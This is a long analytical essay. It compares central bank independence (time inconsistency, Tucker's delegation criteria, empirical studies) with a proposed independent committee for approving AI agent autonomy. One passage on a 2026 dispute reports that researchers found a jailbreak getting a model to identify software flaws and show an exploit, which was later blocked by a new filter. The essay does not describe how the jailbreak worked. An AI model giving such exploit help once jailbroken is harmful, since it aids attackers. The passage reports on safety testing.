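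The problem arises only if k is above zero, because a policymaker content with normal output has no reason to create surprise inflation. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, therefore had to explain why a well-meaning government would want more. One reason they gave is that income taxes and unemployment benefits discourage work, so normal output is lower than it should be. Another is that surprise inflation shrinks the real value of government debt. American public debt was around $1 trillion in 1981, so each unexpected percentage point of inflation saved the government about $10 billion.

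### Reputation and the next election

A government sets policy every year, so it might keep a promise of low inflation so that people believe it the next time. Barro and Gordon compared the "temptation", which is what a government gains by cheating now, with the "enforcement", which is what it loses later because people trust it less. In their example, people who have been fooled expect high inflation for one year and then trust the government again.

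In the numbers above, cheating reduces the country's losses by 2 this year but raises them by 4 next year, from 4 to 8. A government certain to be in office next year would keep its promise. A minister who saw only a 40% chance of surviving the election, and cared only about losses while in office, would count next year's increase as 1.6, which is less than 2, and cheat.

In Barro and Gordon's own formula, the gain from cheating on a promise of zero inflation equals the later loss, so any government that cares even slightly less about next year than this year cannot credibly promise zero. It can sustain only a rate above zero but below what people would expect if they did not trust it at all.

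Barro (1986), in *Reputation and monetary policy*, pointed out two further weaknesses. If everyone knows when the game ends, the government will cheat in the last period, so people won't trust it in the period before, and so on back to the start. The theory also allows many outcomes without predicting which one a country will get. A central bank is less exposed to the first weakness because it has no last term in office, although each of its governors does.

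### Rules, conservative bankers and contracts

Kydland and Prescott proposed simple rules that the public could understand, rather than an independent central bank. They suggested that Congress might write monetary rules into law, with any change taking effect only after two years. This delay would make surprise changes in policy almost impossible, but it would also prevent a country from changing its rules in time to respond to a crisis such as an oil shock.

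*The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) proposes a compromise between a rigid rule and full discretion, which is to appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. Such a banker is less tempted to create surprise inflation, and people know this, so they expect lower inflation. The banker can still respond to unexpected events.

The same model can show the trade-off. Suppose that after everyone has agreed on their pay, output turns out two points higher or lower than expected, with equal probability, and the policymaker can then react. Society's a is still 1.

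| Who sets policy | Average inflation | Average cost to society |
|---|---|---|
| A government that shares society's priorities | 2% | 10 |
| Nobody: the law fixes inflation at zero | 0% | 8 |
| A banker who minds inflation four times as much as society does | 0.5% | 7 |
| A banker who shares society's priorities but pays a fine for inflation | 0% | 6 |

The conservative banker does better than both the government and the fixed rule. A banker who cared only about inflation would do no better than the rule, because output would absorb every shock in full. Rogoff therefore concluded that the ideal banker gives inflation a large but finite weight.

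The last row illustrates the contract that Carl Walsh proposed in 1995, under which the government charges the banker a fixed amount for every point of inflation, 4 units of cost in this example. Because the temptation to inflate is the same every year, the fixed charge cancels it exactly and leaves the banker free to respond to shocks as society would want. Lars Svensson's *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* shows that a suitably low inflation target has the same effect. In the example, the target would have to be two points below the rate society wants. The legislature would then be hoping for the bank to miss the target, and might struggle to explain why it had set it.

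The general idea influenced governments more than the formulas did. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits this research with a large influence on central bank reform in New Zealand, Sweden and Britain. New Zealand's original law partly resembled Walsh's contract, since a governor could lose the job for missing the target. Whether the reforms lowered inflation is a separate, empirical question.

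### Why the experts would keep the promise

A government that appoints a conservative banker may want to dismiss the banker as soon as rates go up, and one that has written a contract may want to waive the fine. Delegation helps only if the law makes such interference difficult and the banker has a reason to stick to the goal.

In *Central Banking and the Rule of Law* (Tucker, 2020), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, complains that the literature that followed Kydland and Prescott assumes somebody will follow the rule, which "wishes away the big problem".

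Tucker's own answer is professional esteem. A central banker who achieves the goal set in law earns the respect of the public and of other experts. If the banker values this respect more than popularity, a future job or a personal vision of the public good, the promise is safer than it would be with a politician facing an election. Tucker adds that this works only if society, or at least officials' peers, can give such esteem. It also requires a clear goal. Tucker writes that a promise to do something vague "is hardly commitment at all", and nobody can admire an official for meeting a target that could mean anything.

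This answer is weaker for AI. Many of the people best able to judge a member of an approval committee work for AI companies or might like to. A member who repeatedly voted against those companies could lose those people's respect and a very well-paid next job. Members who cared most about safety researchers' opinions might instead refuse too much. Wanting esteem would push members toward whatever their own peers admired, which might not be the goal in the statute.

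Licensing might help build a better audience. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes that safety officers inside AI companies could hold a licence from an outside body, which would give them a professional community like those of actuaries and lawyers. The proposal is for a self-regulatory organization, but an approval committee would also benefit from such a profession.

### Expertise is not enough

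Tucker (2018) argues in *Unelected Power*, a talk on his book of the same name, that an insulated body needs expertise, but that expertise alone is not a sufficient reason to insulate it. People often defend delegation on the simpler ground that the subject is technical and politicians don't understand it, but experts can give their advice in public and leave the decision to a politician. Britain did roughly this from 1994 to 1997: the governor advised the chancellor on interest rates, the chancellor decided, and the minutes of their meetings came out a few weeks later.

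In *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, Alesina and Tabellini (2007) give expertise more weight. In their model, politicians want to win elections and officials want to look competent. Officials do better at technical tasks where ability matters more than effort, or where it is very uncertain whether the person in charge has that ability. It is unclear from the model who should handle tasks that redistribute money, although politicians prefer to keep those.

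Alesina and Tabellini list more conditions in their 2003 version. Politicians are better placed to make policy when the public's preferences may change, when several policies have to fit together, or when the losers need compensation. Officials are better placed when time inconsistency is a problem or when a small, powerful group has a lot at stake. In the 2004 version, they also warn that politicians who choose what to delegate generally do not choose what would be best for society.

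AI approvals have features from both lists. Deciding whether an agent can safely run part of a power grid takes rare technical skill, and a few very rich companies care enormously about the answer, which favours leaving the decision to officials. But the public has barely begun to decide how much risk from AI it will accept, and if agents replace a million clerks, somebody has to decide what the clerks are owed. Those questions favour politicians. The model gives no way to weigh these considerations against each other, so it can't settle who should decide.

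### Tucker's criteria

Tucker's book sets out seven delegation criteria, conditions that a public task must meet before a legislature gives it to an insulated body. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints them in full. In summary, a legislature should delegate only after wide public debate, and only if:

1. It can specify the goal.
2. Society's preferences are reasonably stable and concern a major social cost.
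3. The government has a problem committing credibly to a settled policy.
4. People can be confident that the policy tools will work, and a community of experts exists outside the body.
5. The body will not have to make big choices about who gains and loses, about society's values, or about who holds political power.
6. The legislature is able to oversee both the body's work and the system as a whole.
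7. Society can give the body's members the kind of esteem that helps bind them to the goal.

For Tucker, a task must meet all of these requirements, so one that is technical and has a clear goal still doesn't qualify if politicians can already make believable promises about it.

He also gives design precepts for delegation. The law should set a monitorable objective, one that outsiders can tell whether the body is meeting, and should rank the objectives if there are several. Members need job security, control over their tools and a budget that politicians do not reopen every year. They should each have one vote, serve long, staggered terms and publish the principles behind their decisions. No single politician should be able to fill the committee with allies. The statute should spell out any override, a legal power for politicians to set aside the body's decisions, and require them to use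 it openly. The law should also specify who decides what in an emergency that takes the body to the limits of its powers.

The hypothetical approval committee meets many of these precepts, with its nine-year terms, fixed budget and published votes. It does less well on appointments, because one president could choose four of its nine members without anyone else's agreement. It also has no override and no emergency procedure. Tucker's precept that an insulated body should not impose ruinous fines would be harder to satisfy. An order to pull back every agent a company had sold could cost the company more than any fine, and the committee could hardly do its job without that power.

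### Who relies on a promise about AI

The need for credible commitment, one of Tucker's criteria, is what made central banks independent. Whether AI approvals meet this criterion depends partly on whether anyone acts on the government's promises about AI in a way the government would later exploit or give in to.

AI companies might skip required testing if they expect the government to give in. Suppose the government announces that no agent may run a power grid on the objection rung until its maker has tested it for a year. The maker sells it for use on the approval rung and waits. Several grid operators reorganize their control rooms around the agent and lay off most of the night shift. They no longer have enough staff to approve every action, and refusing to move the agent to the objection rung would mean months of disruption. A company that foresaw this would skip the year of testing,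 and the government might well approve the move anyway. The reorganized control rooms play the same role as the houses in the flood plain example, and all five premises hold. If companies expected a committee to refuse, it could get them to do the testing without having to refuse very often.

The public's expectations matter much less in approving AI agents than in the inflation model. In that model, all the lasting harm comes through expectations, because people foresee the surprise inflation and build it into their pay, so the country gets inflation with no benefit. An agent that misreads a sensor and blacks out a city causes the same harm whether or not anyone expected its approval. In Kydland and Prescott's terms, this part of the problem is a game against nature. It would exist even if nobody had heard the government's promise, and a government could reduce it just by making better decisions.

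Another difference is that a surprise that works in the model makes the country better off, lowering its loss from 4 to 2, whereas persuading people that a dangerous agent is safe brings no such gain.

Financial regulation is a closer precedent for approving AI autonomy than interest-rate setting is. Money and Banking argues that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, had no serious commitment problem while it mostly enforced disclosure rules, and so is less independent than the Federal Reserve. Its position changed after the 2008 financial crisis, when market regulators took on more responsibility for keeping the financial system resilient. Politicians may benefit from a boom that makes voters feel rich and leave the crash to their successors. Approving AI autonomy creates the same incentive if the savings come this year and an accident follows five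 years later.

Foreign governments may also rely on promises. A rival might hold back its own AI systems if it believed that America would do the same, and an American refusal to approve a system would be more convincing if the president could not quickly reverse it. But the rival would also consider when the law allowed overrides, and it would still have to find out what American companies were doing.

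### The Fable 5 episode

A dispute in June 2026 shows how elected governments handle such decisions without a settled process. It was about access to two models, not whether to give an AI more autonomy, but the political pressures were similar.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which set up the voluntary review, explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing or pre-clearance, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group working on cyber defence.

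At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. It could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The order did not give details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Just Security reported that the government published neither the order nor its legal basis. The government was most likely using export control law, which it had never before enforced against access to an AI model, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

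The two sides disagreed about the facts. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said this amounted to the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaws were minor. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had a strong interest in that conclusion, but the government offered no public evidence against it.

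After talks, the government let a group of American organizations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its models, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for joint research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the work with Anthropic would "strengthen America's leadership in AI", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

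*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government, besides restricting Anthropic, asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Thomas writes that informal negotiations ended both sets of restrictions, and that neither the developers nor, apparently, the government thought the improvised approach was working.

The government's promise not to require pre-clearance had lasted ten days. Customers had begun to rely on Fable 5 and lost it within hours. The government was reacting to a worrying report. Nothing suggests that it made the promise to lure companies into releasing models it could then restrict, so this was not quite the Barro-Gordon problem. A good rule would also let a government react to new evidence, as long as the government had said beforehand what kind of evidence would count. Transformer's *Washington made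 a frontier AI model disappear* objects that there was no formal testing process and no agreed threshold for danger.

The same gap makes the reversal hard to judge. The new filter was a legitimate reason to lift the controls, but the government also had other reasons. Rozenshtein notes that a long ban could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry. Anthropic says that government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, which leaves it unclear why the old ones had justified an order. An approval committee could have made the same two decisions, but it would have had to publish its reasons for each.

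The episode also points to an argument for insulation that is separate from time inconsistency. Tucker argues that a president or prime minister who controlled the printing of money could use inflation as a tax without asking the legislature, so the executive should be the last to hold that power. A government that can switch off a company's main product has similar leverage. Anthropic had already fallen out with the Pentagon by refusing to allow its models to be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, observes that open hostility with the administration could have interfered with the share sale. A company in that position has reason to agree to things that no law requires, though none of this shows that the government used the order to punish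 Anthropic.

### Too early or too late

Politicians have several reasons to approve AI autonomy too early. Faster growth and cheaper public services may arrive before the next election. Military leaders worry that a rival will let its systems act faster. AI companies can pay for a lot of lobbying, while the people an accident would hurt don't yet know that they would be its victims.

Politicians also have reasons to approve too late. If an approved system causes an accident, the victims can be identified and journalists will ask who signed the approval. Delay draws less scrutiny, because nobody can identify the patient who would have lived if a hospital's agent had been allowed to act sooner. A government may also delay approval because it dislikes a particular company. In June the administration ruled out compulsory approval, imposed it, and then ruled it out again in less than a month,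 so it is hard to say which way it leaned.

This complicates the analogy with central banks. In the inflation model, the mistake always goes in the same direction because k is above zero, so Rogoff could propose correcting it by appointing someone who leans the other way. A legislature that appointed unusually cautious people to an approval committee would correct a bias toward early approval but worsen a bias toward late approval.

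The most likely pattern may be a cycle in which politicians are too permissive while things go well and too strict after a disaster. The remedy is a committee that resists pressure in either direction and whose members tolerate about as much risk as the public does. It would resemble the central banker under Walsh's contract more than Rogoff's conservative central banker, though nobody has worked out what the committee's contract would penalize.

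### Short-termism without the model

The commitment argument has faced a similar difficulty in monetary policy. In a 2017 exchange that Tucker quotes, former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers argued that time inconsistency "loses its force" when the main problem is too little inflation. Politicians' bias toward inflation would then roughly suit the country's needs, and Summers thought central bank independence might no longer be justified in its existing form.

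Tucker replied that the commitment problem is wider than the temptation to create surprise inflation. After 2008, economies needed very low interest rates. Politicians might have done too little because low rates hurt savers, who vote. If they had tried to do more, people might have suspected them of planning to inflate away the government's debts. An official with a clear mandate and a secure job could raise or lower rates as needed.

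The same reply would support an approval committee. It requires only that politicians give too much weight to what happens before the next election, and that some of the important effects of AI autonomy come later. It doesn't depend on anyone's expectations about inflation or anything else, and the bias can change direction from year to year. This argument fits AI better than the Barro-Gordon model does, and the flood-plain problem with companies strengthens the case for a committee.

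But politicians also put off repairing bridges, funding pensions and cutting carbon emissions. If a country insulated every decision with delayed consequences from politics, voters would have little left to decide. Tucker accepts that most of government has trouble making credible commitments, so he requires much more than a commitment problem before elected politicians delegate a task. He contrasts financial stability, where he thinks the public broadly agrees on the purpose, with environmental policy, where he thinks it doesn't. AI autonomy is currently closer to environmental policy, because people who agree that AI should be safe still disagree about how much growth, convenience or military advantage they would give up for safety.

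## What independence has delivered

Economists have studied for more than thirty years whether countries with independent central banks have lower inflation. Most find that they do, but it is much less clear that independence is the reason. The cause matters for AI because some of the evidence is about protecting officials from politicians in general, and some is only about monetary policy.

### Turning a law into a number

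To compare countries, researchers first have to score their central bank laws. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) does this for up to 72 countries between 1950 and 1989. It marks 16 features of each law from 0 to 1, with 1 the most independent. A governor's term of more than eight years gets 1, a term of five years gets 0.5, and a term of less than four years gets 0. The mark for dismissal is 0 if the government can dismiss the governor unconditionally, and 0.83 if it can do so only for reasons unrelated to policy.

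Each country's score is a weighted average of its marks. The governor's appointment and job security count for 20%, control over policy for 15%, and the bank's legal goal for 15%. A law that names only price stability earns a higher mark than one that adds full employment. Limits on lending to the government count for the remaining half, because a government that can borrow freely from its central bank can pay its bills with newly created money.

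Only about a third of the score measures how well the law protects officials and their decisions from politicians. The mark for the goal instead measures how much priority the law gives to controlling inflation.

The table shows some of the results for the 1980s, with inflation converted from logarithms into ordinary percentages.

| Country | Legal score | Changes of governor | Average inflation |
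|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 0.69 | 1 | 3% |
| United States | 0.48 | 1 | 5% |
| Turkey | 0.46 | 4 | 51% |
| Argentina | 0.40 | 10 | About 320% |
| Iceland | 0.34 | 0 | 38% |
| New Zealand | 0.24 | 3 | 13% |
| Japan | 0.18 | 3 | 3% |
| Belgium | 0.17 | 2 | 5% |

West Germany fits well with the theory that a legally independent central bank keeps inflation low. But Japan and Belgium had low inflation with weak legal protections, and Turkey had high inflation even though its law was nearly as good as America's on paper.

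### The first comparisons

Grilli, Masciandaro and Tabellini made one of the earliest comparisons in 1991. They scored rich countries' central banks separately for political and economic independence, and higher scores of both kinds went with lower inflation, as Campillo and Miron (1997) recount in *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?*

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) averaged that index with an older one and compared 16 rich countries. Countries with more independent banks had lower and steadier inflation. The correlation was "near perfect", a phrase quoted in *The Myth of Central Bank Independence* (Cargill, 2016). Alesina and Summers found little sign that independence affected growth, unemployment or real interest rates, so it seemed that a country could have lower inflation without slower growth or higher unemployment.

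That impression was too generous. Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, points to evidence that bringing inflation down eliminates at least as many jobs in countries with independent central banks as elsewhere, and apparently more. An average over three decades can hide a bad recession, and the people who lose their jobs in it bear much of the harm.

Cukierman and colleagues found that a higher score for legal independence went with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where the better predictor was how often the governor changed. Argentine governors had a legal term of four years, but by tradition they offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed, and they lasted about a year on average. Cukierman and colleagues estimated that a developing country with 11% inflation could expect about 23% if it began replacing its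 governor every two years instead of every five.

Governments also sack central bank governors because inflation is high, which explains some of the link between turnover and inflation. Cukierman and colleagues found that frequent changes of governor predicted higher inflation in the next decade, and that high inflation predicted more changes of governor.

They also tested which parts of the law mattered in industrial countries. The limits on lending to the government accounted for the whole result. The rules on the governor, control over policy and the bank's goal added nothing they could detect.

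### Fifty years of reforms

Early researchers mostly compared countries with each other because few countries had changed their laws, but many have since done so. *Trends in central bank independence* (Romelli, 2024) scores the laws of 155 countries from 1923 to 2023, adds questions about finances and accountability, and finds a continuing trend toward more independence in both richer and poorer countries. *Revisiting Central Bank Independence in the World* (Garriga, 2025) presents another dataset, which covers 192 countries since 1970.

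These data let researchers compare a country before and after a reform. *Long run inflation* (Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli, 2025) counts 348 reforms since 1972 that increased independence and 95 that reduced it. It estimates their effect on inflation in 134 countries, controlling for each country's recent inflation and for events that affected every country in the same year.

Their main point is that the effect builds up. High inflation tends to persist, and in their model the previous four years' inflation has a combined weight of about 0.64 in this year's. A reform that initially lowers inflation by one point therefore lowers it by 1/(1 − 0.64), or about 2.8 points, after roughly ten years.

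If a country's score rose from 0.25 to 0.75, inflation would eventually be about 3.7 points lower in a rich country and 10 points lower in a developing one. Few countries have made such a large change. The average score in rich countries rose from 0.48 in the 1970s to 0.77 in the years since 2018. By the same estimates, that increase would eventually lower inflation by about 2 points.

These results contradict the older finding that laws don't matter in developing countries. Garriga and Rodriguez (2019) also found, in a study of 118 developing countries, that more legal independence went with lower inflation, especially in democracies. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Central Bank Independence and Inflation*, independence helps explain the fall in inflation since the 1980s more in emerging and developing economies than in advanced ones. Athanasopoulos and colleagues suggest that the findings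 changed because earlier researchers had few reforms to study. More than half of the developing countries' reforms have come since 2010.

It is still hard to separate a new central bank law's effect on inflation from the effects of everything else a reforming government does. Athanasopoulos and colleagues tried to do so by using outside influences on the law, such as neighbouring countries' laws and loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). But a government with an IMF loan has usually also promised to cut its deficit, which can lower inflation by itself.

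### One central bank at a time

Evidence from within a single country avoids some of these problems, since its culture and banking system change slowly.

The British government sells both ordinary bonds and bonds whose payments rise with inflation, and the gap between their yields shows roughly how much inflation investors expect. The gap narrowed after Gordon Brown announced in May 1997 that the Bank of England would set interest rates, so investors evidently expected the new arrangement to bring lower inflation. But Brown raised interest rates by a quarter of a point on the same day, which may explain part of the narrowing. The gap also measures only what investors expected, so it can't show whether inflation actually fell.

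The best evidence on political pressure comes from the United States. *Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel, 2026) uses presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016 to document more than 800 meetings, calls and other contacts with Federal Reserve officials. Richard Nixon had 160 of these and Bill Clinton had six.

A president might contact the Federal Reserve's chair for advice in a recession, so Drechsel built the analysis around an episode that was clearly political. In late 1971 Nixon wanted lower interest rates before the 1972 election, and he had 17 contacts in one quarter with Arthur Burns, the chair at the time. Nixon later told an adviser that "war is going to be declared if he doesn't come around some." Burns never admits in his diary to giving in. But of the 22 dissenting votes on the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee between Burns's arrival and the election, 20 were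 for tighter policy than Burns got. After the election, most dissenters wanted easier policy.

Drechsel used a statistical model to estimate how presidential pressure on the Federal Reserve affects the economy. Half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, raises prices by about 7% over the following decade, or roughly 0.7 percentage points of extra inflation a year. It does not improve output or employment.

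Drechsel partly assumed this result. He defined pressure as something that brings more contacts, lower interest rates and, at first, higher prices, which ruled out an initial fall in prices. He did not assume the size of the price increase, its persistence or the lack of any gain in output. These findings also hold when he adds President Johnson's pressure on the Federal Reserve in the 1960s.

Burns had much the same legal protection as later chairs, so an index based on statutes would miss the episode. Counting meetings also misses some political pressure. President Trump had only nine contacts with the chair in his first term, according to Drechsel, but he criticized the Federal Reserve in public and in 2025 tried to remove one of its governors, Lisa Cook.

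In Turkey, the president put open pressure on the central bank. The bank raised its main interest rate to 19% in March 2021, and two days later President Erdoğan, who believes that high interest rates cause inflation, dismissed its governor, Naci Ağbal. Ağbal's successor cut the rate to 14% by December, the currency collapsed, and official inflation rose from 16% to 85% by October 2022. Energy prices were rising sharply in other countries too, but euro area inflation that month was just under 11%. After winning re-election in 2023, Erdoğan let a new team raise the rate to 50%, but inflation was still about 31% in late 2025.

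One country can't prove a general rule, and Turkey had a long history of high inflation. But events there happened in the order the theory predicts, and almost no other central bank would have made those interest rate cuts.

Governments can influence a central bank without dismissing its governor by appointing someone who shares their views. Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *(In)dependent Central Banks*, used biographies, press coverage and experts' opinions to judge why governments had chosen particular governors. They found that appointments have become more political since the 1980s, especially after reforms meant to protect central banks from politics. Political appointments were associated with less independence in practice and worse economic results.

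### Whether independence is the cause

Posen offered a different explanation for the early correlations between central bank independence and low inflation. He argued that banks and other financial firms oppose inflation, and that where they are united and influential, they get both low inflation and an independent central bank, which they defend when it raises interest rates. Where nobody defends the central bank, he argued, a law granting it independence will not keep inflation down for long.

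To test this, Posen scored 17 rich countries on financial opposition to inflation. A country scored higher if its banks could combine several kinds of financial business, if someone other than the central bank supervised them, if it had a federal constitution, and if its parliament had few parties. Between 1950 and 1989, countries with higher scores had more independent central banks and lower inflation. Once Posen controlled for these scores, legal independence no longer predicted inflation.

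The score is a rough measure, since a federal constitution could affect inflation in many ways unrelated to banks. Campillo and Miron found that financial opposition explained little of the difference in inflation between countries. The Nixon episode is also hard to explain with Posen's theory, because the number of White House meetings changed much faster than the American financial sector did.

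Campillo and Miron also had doubts about independence. Across 18 high-income countries from 1973 to 1994, those with more independent central banks had lower inflation when no other influences were considered. A gap in legal independence as large as the one between Belgium and West Germany was associated with a difference in inflation of nearly 4 percentage points a year. That estimate fell by more than half, and was no longer statistically significant, once they allowed for influences such as trade, government debt and past inflation. Countries that imported more had lower inflation, and those that started with more debt had higher inflation.

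This result is weaker than it looks. The study estimated the effects of nine influences from only 18 countries, which left little chance of detecting any but the largest. The nine included inflation between 1948 and 1972. If West Germany had low inflation in those years because its central bank was already independent, adjusting for that inflation removes part of the effect of independence from the estimate.

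Cargill objects that the indices don't measure independence at all. The main example is Japan, whose central bank had little legal independence before 1998. Cargill argues that the bank had far more independence in practice than in law from 1973 to 1993, and less in practice than in law after the law changed. Using the early data, with a correction to Japan's score, Cargill calculated that inflation between 1961 and 1997 should have averaged 7.2% in Japan and 4.0% in the United States, but it averaged 4.7% in both.

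Random errors in the independence scores would usually make a real link with inflation look weaker, so they can't easily explain why so many researchers found one. Cargill cites a review of 59 studies that still found a significant link in rich countries. Systematic errors are more worrying. Some early indices gave the Bank of Japan a high score without documents to support it, and since Japan had low inflation, this made the correlation look stronger.

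Together, these objections make the rich-country correlations weak evidence that independence laws lower inflation. The evidence that political pressure raises inflation is stronger, because it comes from changes within a country and economists can trace how the pressure worked.

### Inflation after the pandemic

Independent central banks presided over the worst inflation in forty years. It reached 9.1% in the United States in June 2022 and 11.1% in Britain that October, against targets of 2%. The Federal Reserve had kept its interest rate near zero until March 2022, when inflation was already about 8%.

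Defenders of independence reply that the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had disrupted supplies of goods and energy, and there is good evidence for this. Marginal Revolution's *What matters for central banks?* (2025) reports a study of 37 advanced economies in which the 2022 surge in inflation depended mainly on imports from Russia and how they combined with growth after the pandemic. Inflation also differed widely between euro area countries, which share a central bank. In August 2022 it was about 25% in Estonia and under 7% in France.

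The same study found that independence had no significant effect on inflation in the calmer decades before. By then most of these countries had independent central banks and low inflation, so they differed little in either. The study also found that the overall quality of a country's institutions mattered more, which supports Posen's and Cargill's view that a central bank law does not work on its own.

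A second reply is that inflation came down without a deep recession because people still trusted central banks to control it. By June 2024 inflation was 3% in the United States and 2% in Britain, and American unemployment was about 4%. Unemployment had passed 10% when the Federal Reserve brought inflation down in the early 1980s. But if supply problems caused most of the recent inflation, as the first reply holds, their end would explain most of the fall, and central banks' credibility would explain less of it. Inflation in Britain is back above target, which will test that credibility further.

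None of this shows that politicians would have done better. According to the commitment argument, independent officials won't create inflation to win elections, and nobody has shown that they did so in 2021. They misjudged how long inflation would last, and so did many politicians and private forecasters. Independence protects officials from pressure but doesn't improve their forecasts, and an AI approval committee could make the same kind of mistake.

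### What an AI approver could borrow

Much of this record is specific to money and doesn't apply to AI. The effect on inflation builds up over ten years partly because wages and prices respond to past inflation, and approvals of AI autonomy have no obvious equivalent. AI approvers also couldn't copy the limits on lending to the government, which explained the whole correlation in the industrial countries that Cukierman and colleagues studied. The features that an approval committee would copy, such as long terms and protection from dismissal, had no detectable effect of their own.

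Limits on central bank lending to the government are flat prohibitions, which work even if the governor is weak. If the same is true of AI, a law that bans certain increases in autonomy might achieve more than one that protects the people who decide on them.

The evidence on how politicians get around legal protection does carry over to AI. Argentina's resignations, Turkey's dismissals, Nixon's meetings and the rise in political appointments all involved pressure on people, and a government could put the same pressure on officials who approve AI systems. A president who wanted an agent approved quickly could call the committee's chair or wait for a vacancy. One simple safeguard would be to make the committee publish its contacts with politicians and companies within days, whereas Burns's diary did not become public until 2008.

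Posen's argument also applies to AI approvals, where it is discouraging. Central banks have had the support of a rich and well-organized industry. AI companies are also rich and well organized, but they gain from approvals, so a committee that often refused approval would need other defenders.

The biggest difference is the amount of evidence. Athanasopoulos and colleagues had 5,141 annual observations of inflation, from countries with very different laws. Central banks also make the same kind of small decision repeatedly. The Bank of England votes eight times a year, usually on whether to move one interest rate by a quarter of a point, and it can reverse a mistake at the next meeting. An approval committee would learn less from each vote, because the results of letting one agent pay invoices are little help in deciding whether another should run a power grid. No country has yet had an insulated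 body approving AI autonomy, and if a country created one tomorrow, AI companies would release many new generations of models before it had a ten-year record.

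## Whether the goal can be stated and checked

Anyone can check how close inflation is to the Bank of England's 2% target, because the Office for National Statistics, which is separate from the Bank, publishes a new figure every month. An AI approval committee would need a goal that outsiders could check in a similar way, and such a goal is hard to write.

### Rules for the objective and rules for the instrument

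Lawyers distinguish rules, which are specific enough for people to agree on whether someone has followed them, from standards, which call for judgment. Tucker applies the distinction to central banks. A law can give a central bank three kinds of instruction:

| Instruction | Type | What the experts decide |
|---|---|---|
| Set the interest rate by this formula | Rule for the instrument | Almost nothing |
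| Keep inflation at 2% a year | Rule for the objective | How to get there |
| Keep prices stable and employment full over the medium to long term | Standard | How to get there, and much of what "there" means |

The best-known formula comes from the economist John Taylor, who proposed a version of it in 1993:

interest rate = r + inflation + ½(inflation − target) + ½(output gap)

The output gap is how far output is above or below normal. The equilibrium real interest rate, r, is the rate after inflation that keeps the economy steady, and nobody can observe it. British inflation was 2.6% in June 2026. If output was normal and r was 2%, the formula gives an interest rate of 2 + 2.6 + 0.3 = 4.9%. If r was 0.5%, it gives 3.4%. By this formula, the actual rate of 3.75% was either much too low or a little too high, depending on the value of r, which economists dispute.

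Tucker doubts that legislators could explain r to a voter, but he thinks they could explain why low and stable inflation is good, so he wants the law to contain a rule for the objective. He still wants the central bank to publicly compare its decisions with one or more formulas and explain why it sometimes departs from them.

A rule that defines the objective limits what the experts can do. A member of the Monetary Policy Committee who wants 4% inflation to protect jobs cannot vote for it without defying the remit. The rule also separates the blame. In Tucker's scheme, officials answer to the legislature for how well they pursue the goal, and legislators answer to voters for choosing the goal and keeping the arrangement. If the goal is vague, officials can always say they met it, and legislators can always say the officials misread it. Tucker thinks this gives members of Congress strong incentives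 to write vague mandates.

Even with a numerical target, people still have to judge officials' performance. In *Report to the Treasury Committee* (Bailey, 2026), the Bank's governor had to explain a rise in headline inflation to MPs, and argued that underlying inflation was still falling. MPs could reject that explanation, but nobody could dispute how far inflation was from the target.

### Why financial stability is harder to check

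Central banks usually have a second job, maintaining financial stability, which includes preventing banking crises. In *Central bank independence – in need of further thinking*, a speech at Columbia University in April 2026, Bailey (2026) argued that independence is less robust for this job because the goal is harder to define and measure. "Success in the world of financial stability comes when nothing happens," Bailey said. No single number can capture it, threats could come from many directions, and it is difficult to say where acceptable risk ends and potential instability begins.

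But the absence of a crisis is weak evidence that regulators have succeeded. Money and Banking mentions Tucker's idea of a legal limit on how often to expect a crisis like that of 2008. Suppose the limit were one every 50 years. Regulators who met it would have an 82% chance of getting through a decade without a crisis. Lax regulators who allowed one every 20 years would still have a 61% chance, so a decade without a crisis would barely help distinguish the two.

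Money and Banking adds that much of the relevant information belongs to individual banks and is confidential, and that regulators have to negotiate with their foreign counterparts in private. The blog has suggested measuring the danger with GDP at Risk, an estimate of how badly the economy might do in an unusually bad year. But the estimate comes from a model, and two reasonable models can produce different estimates.

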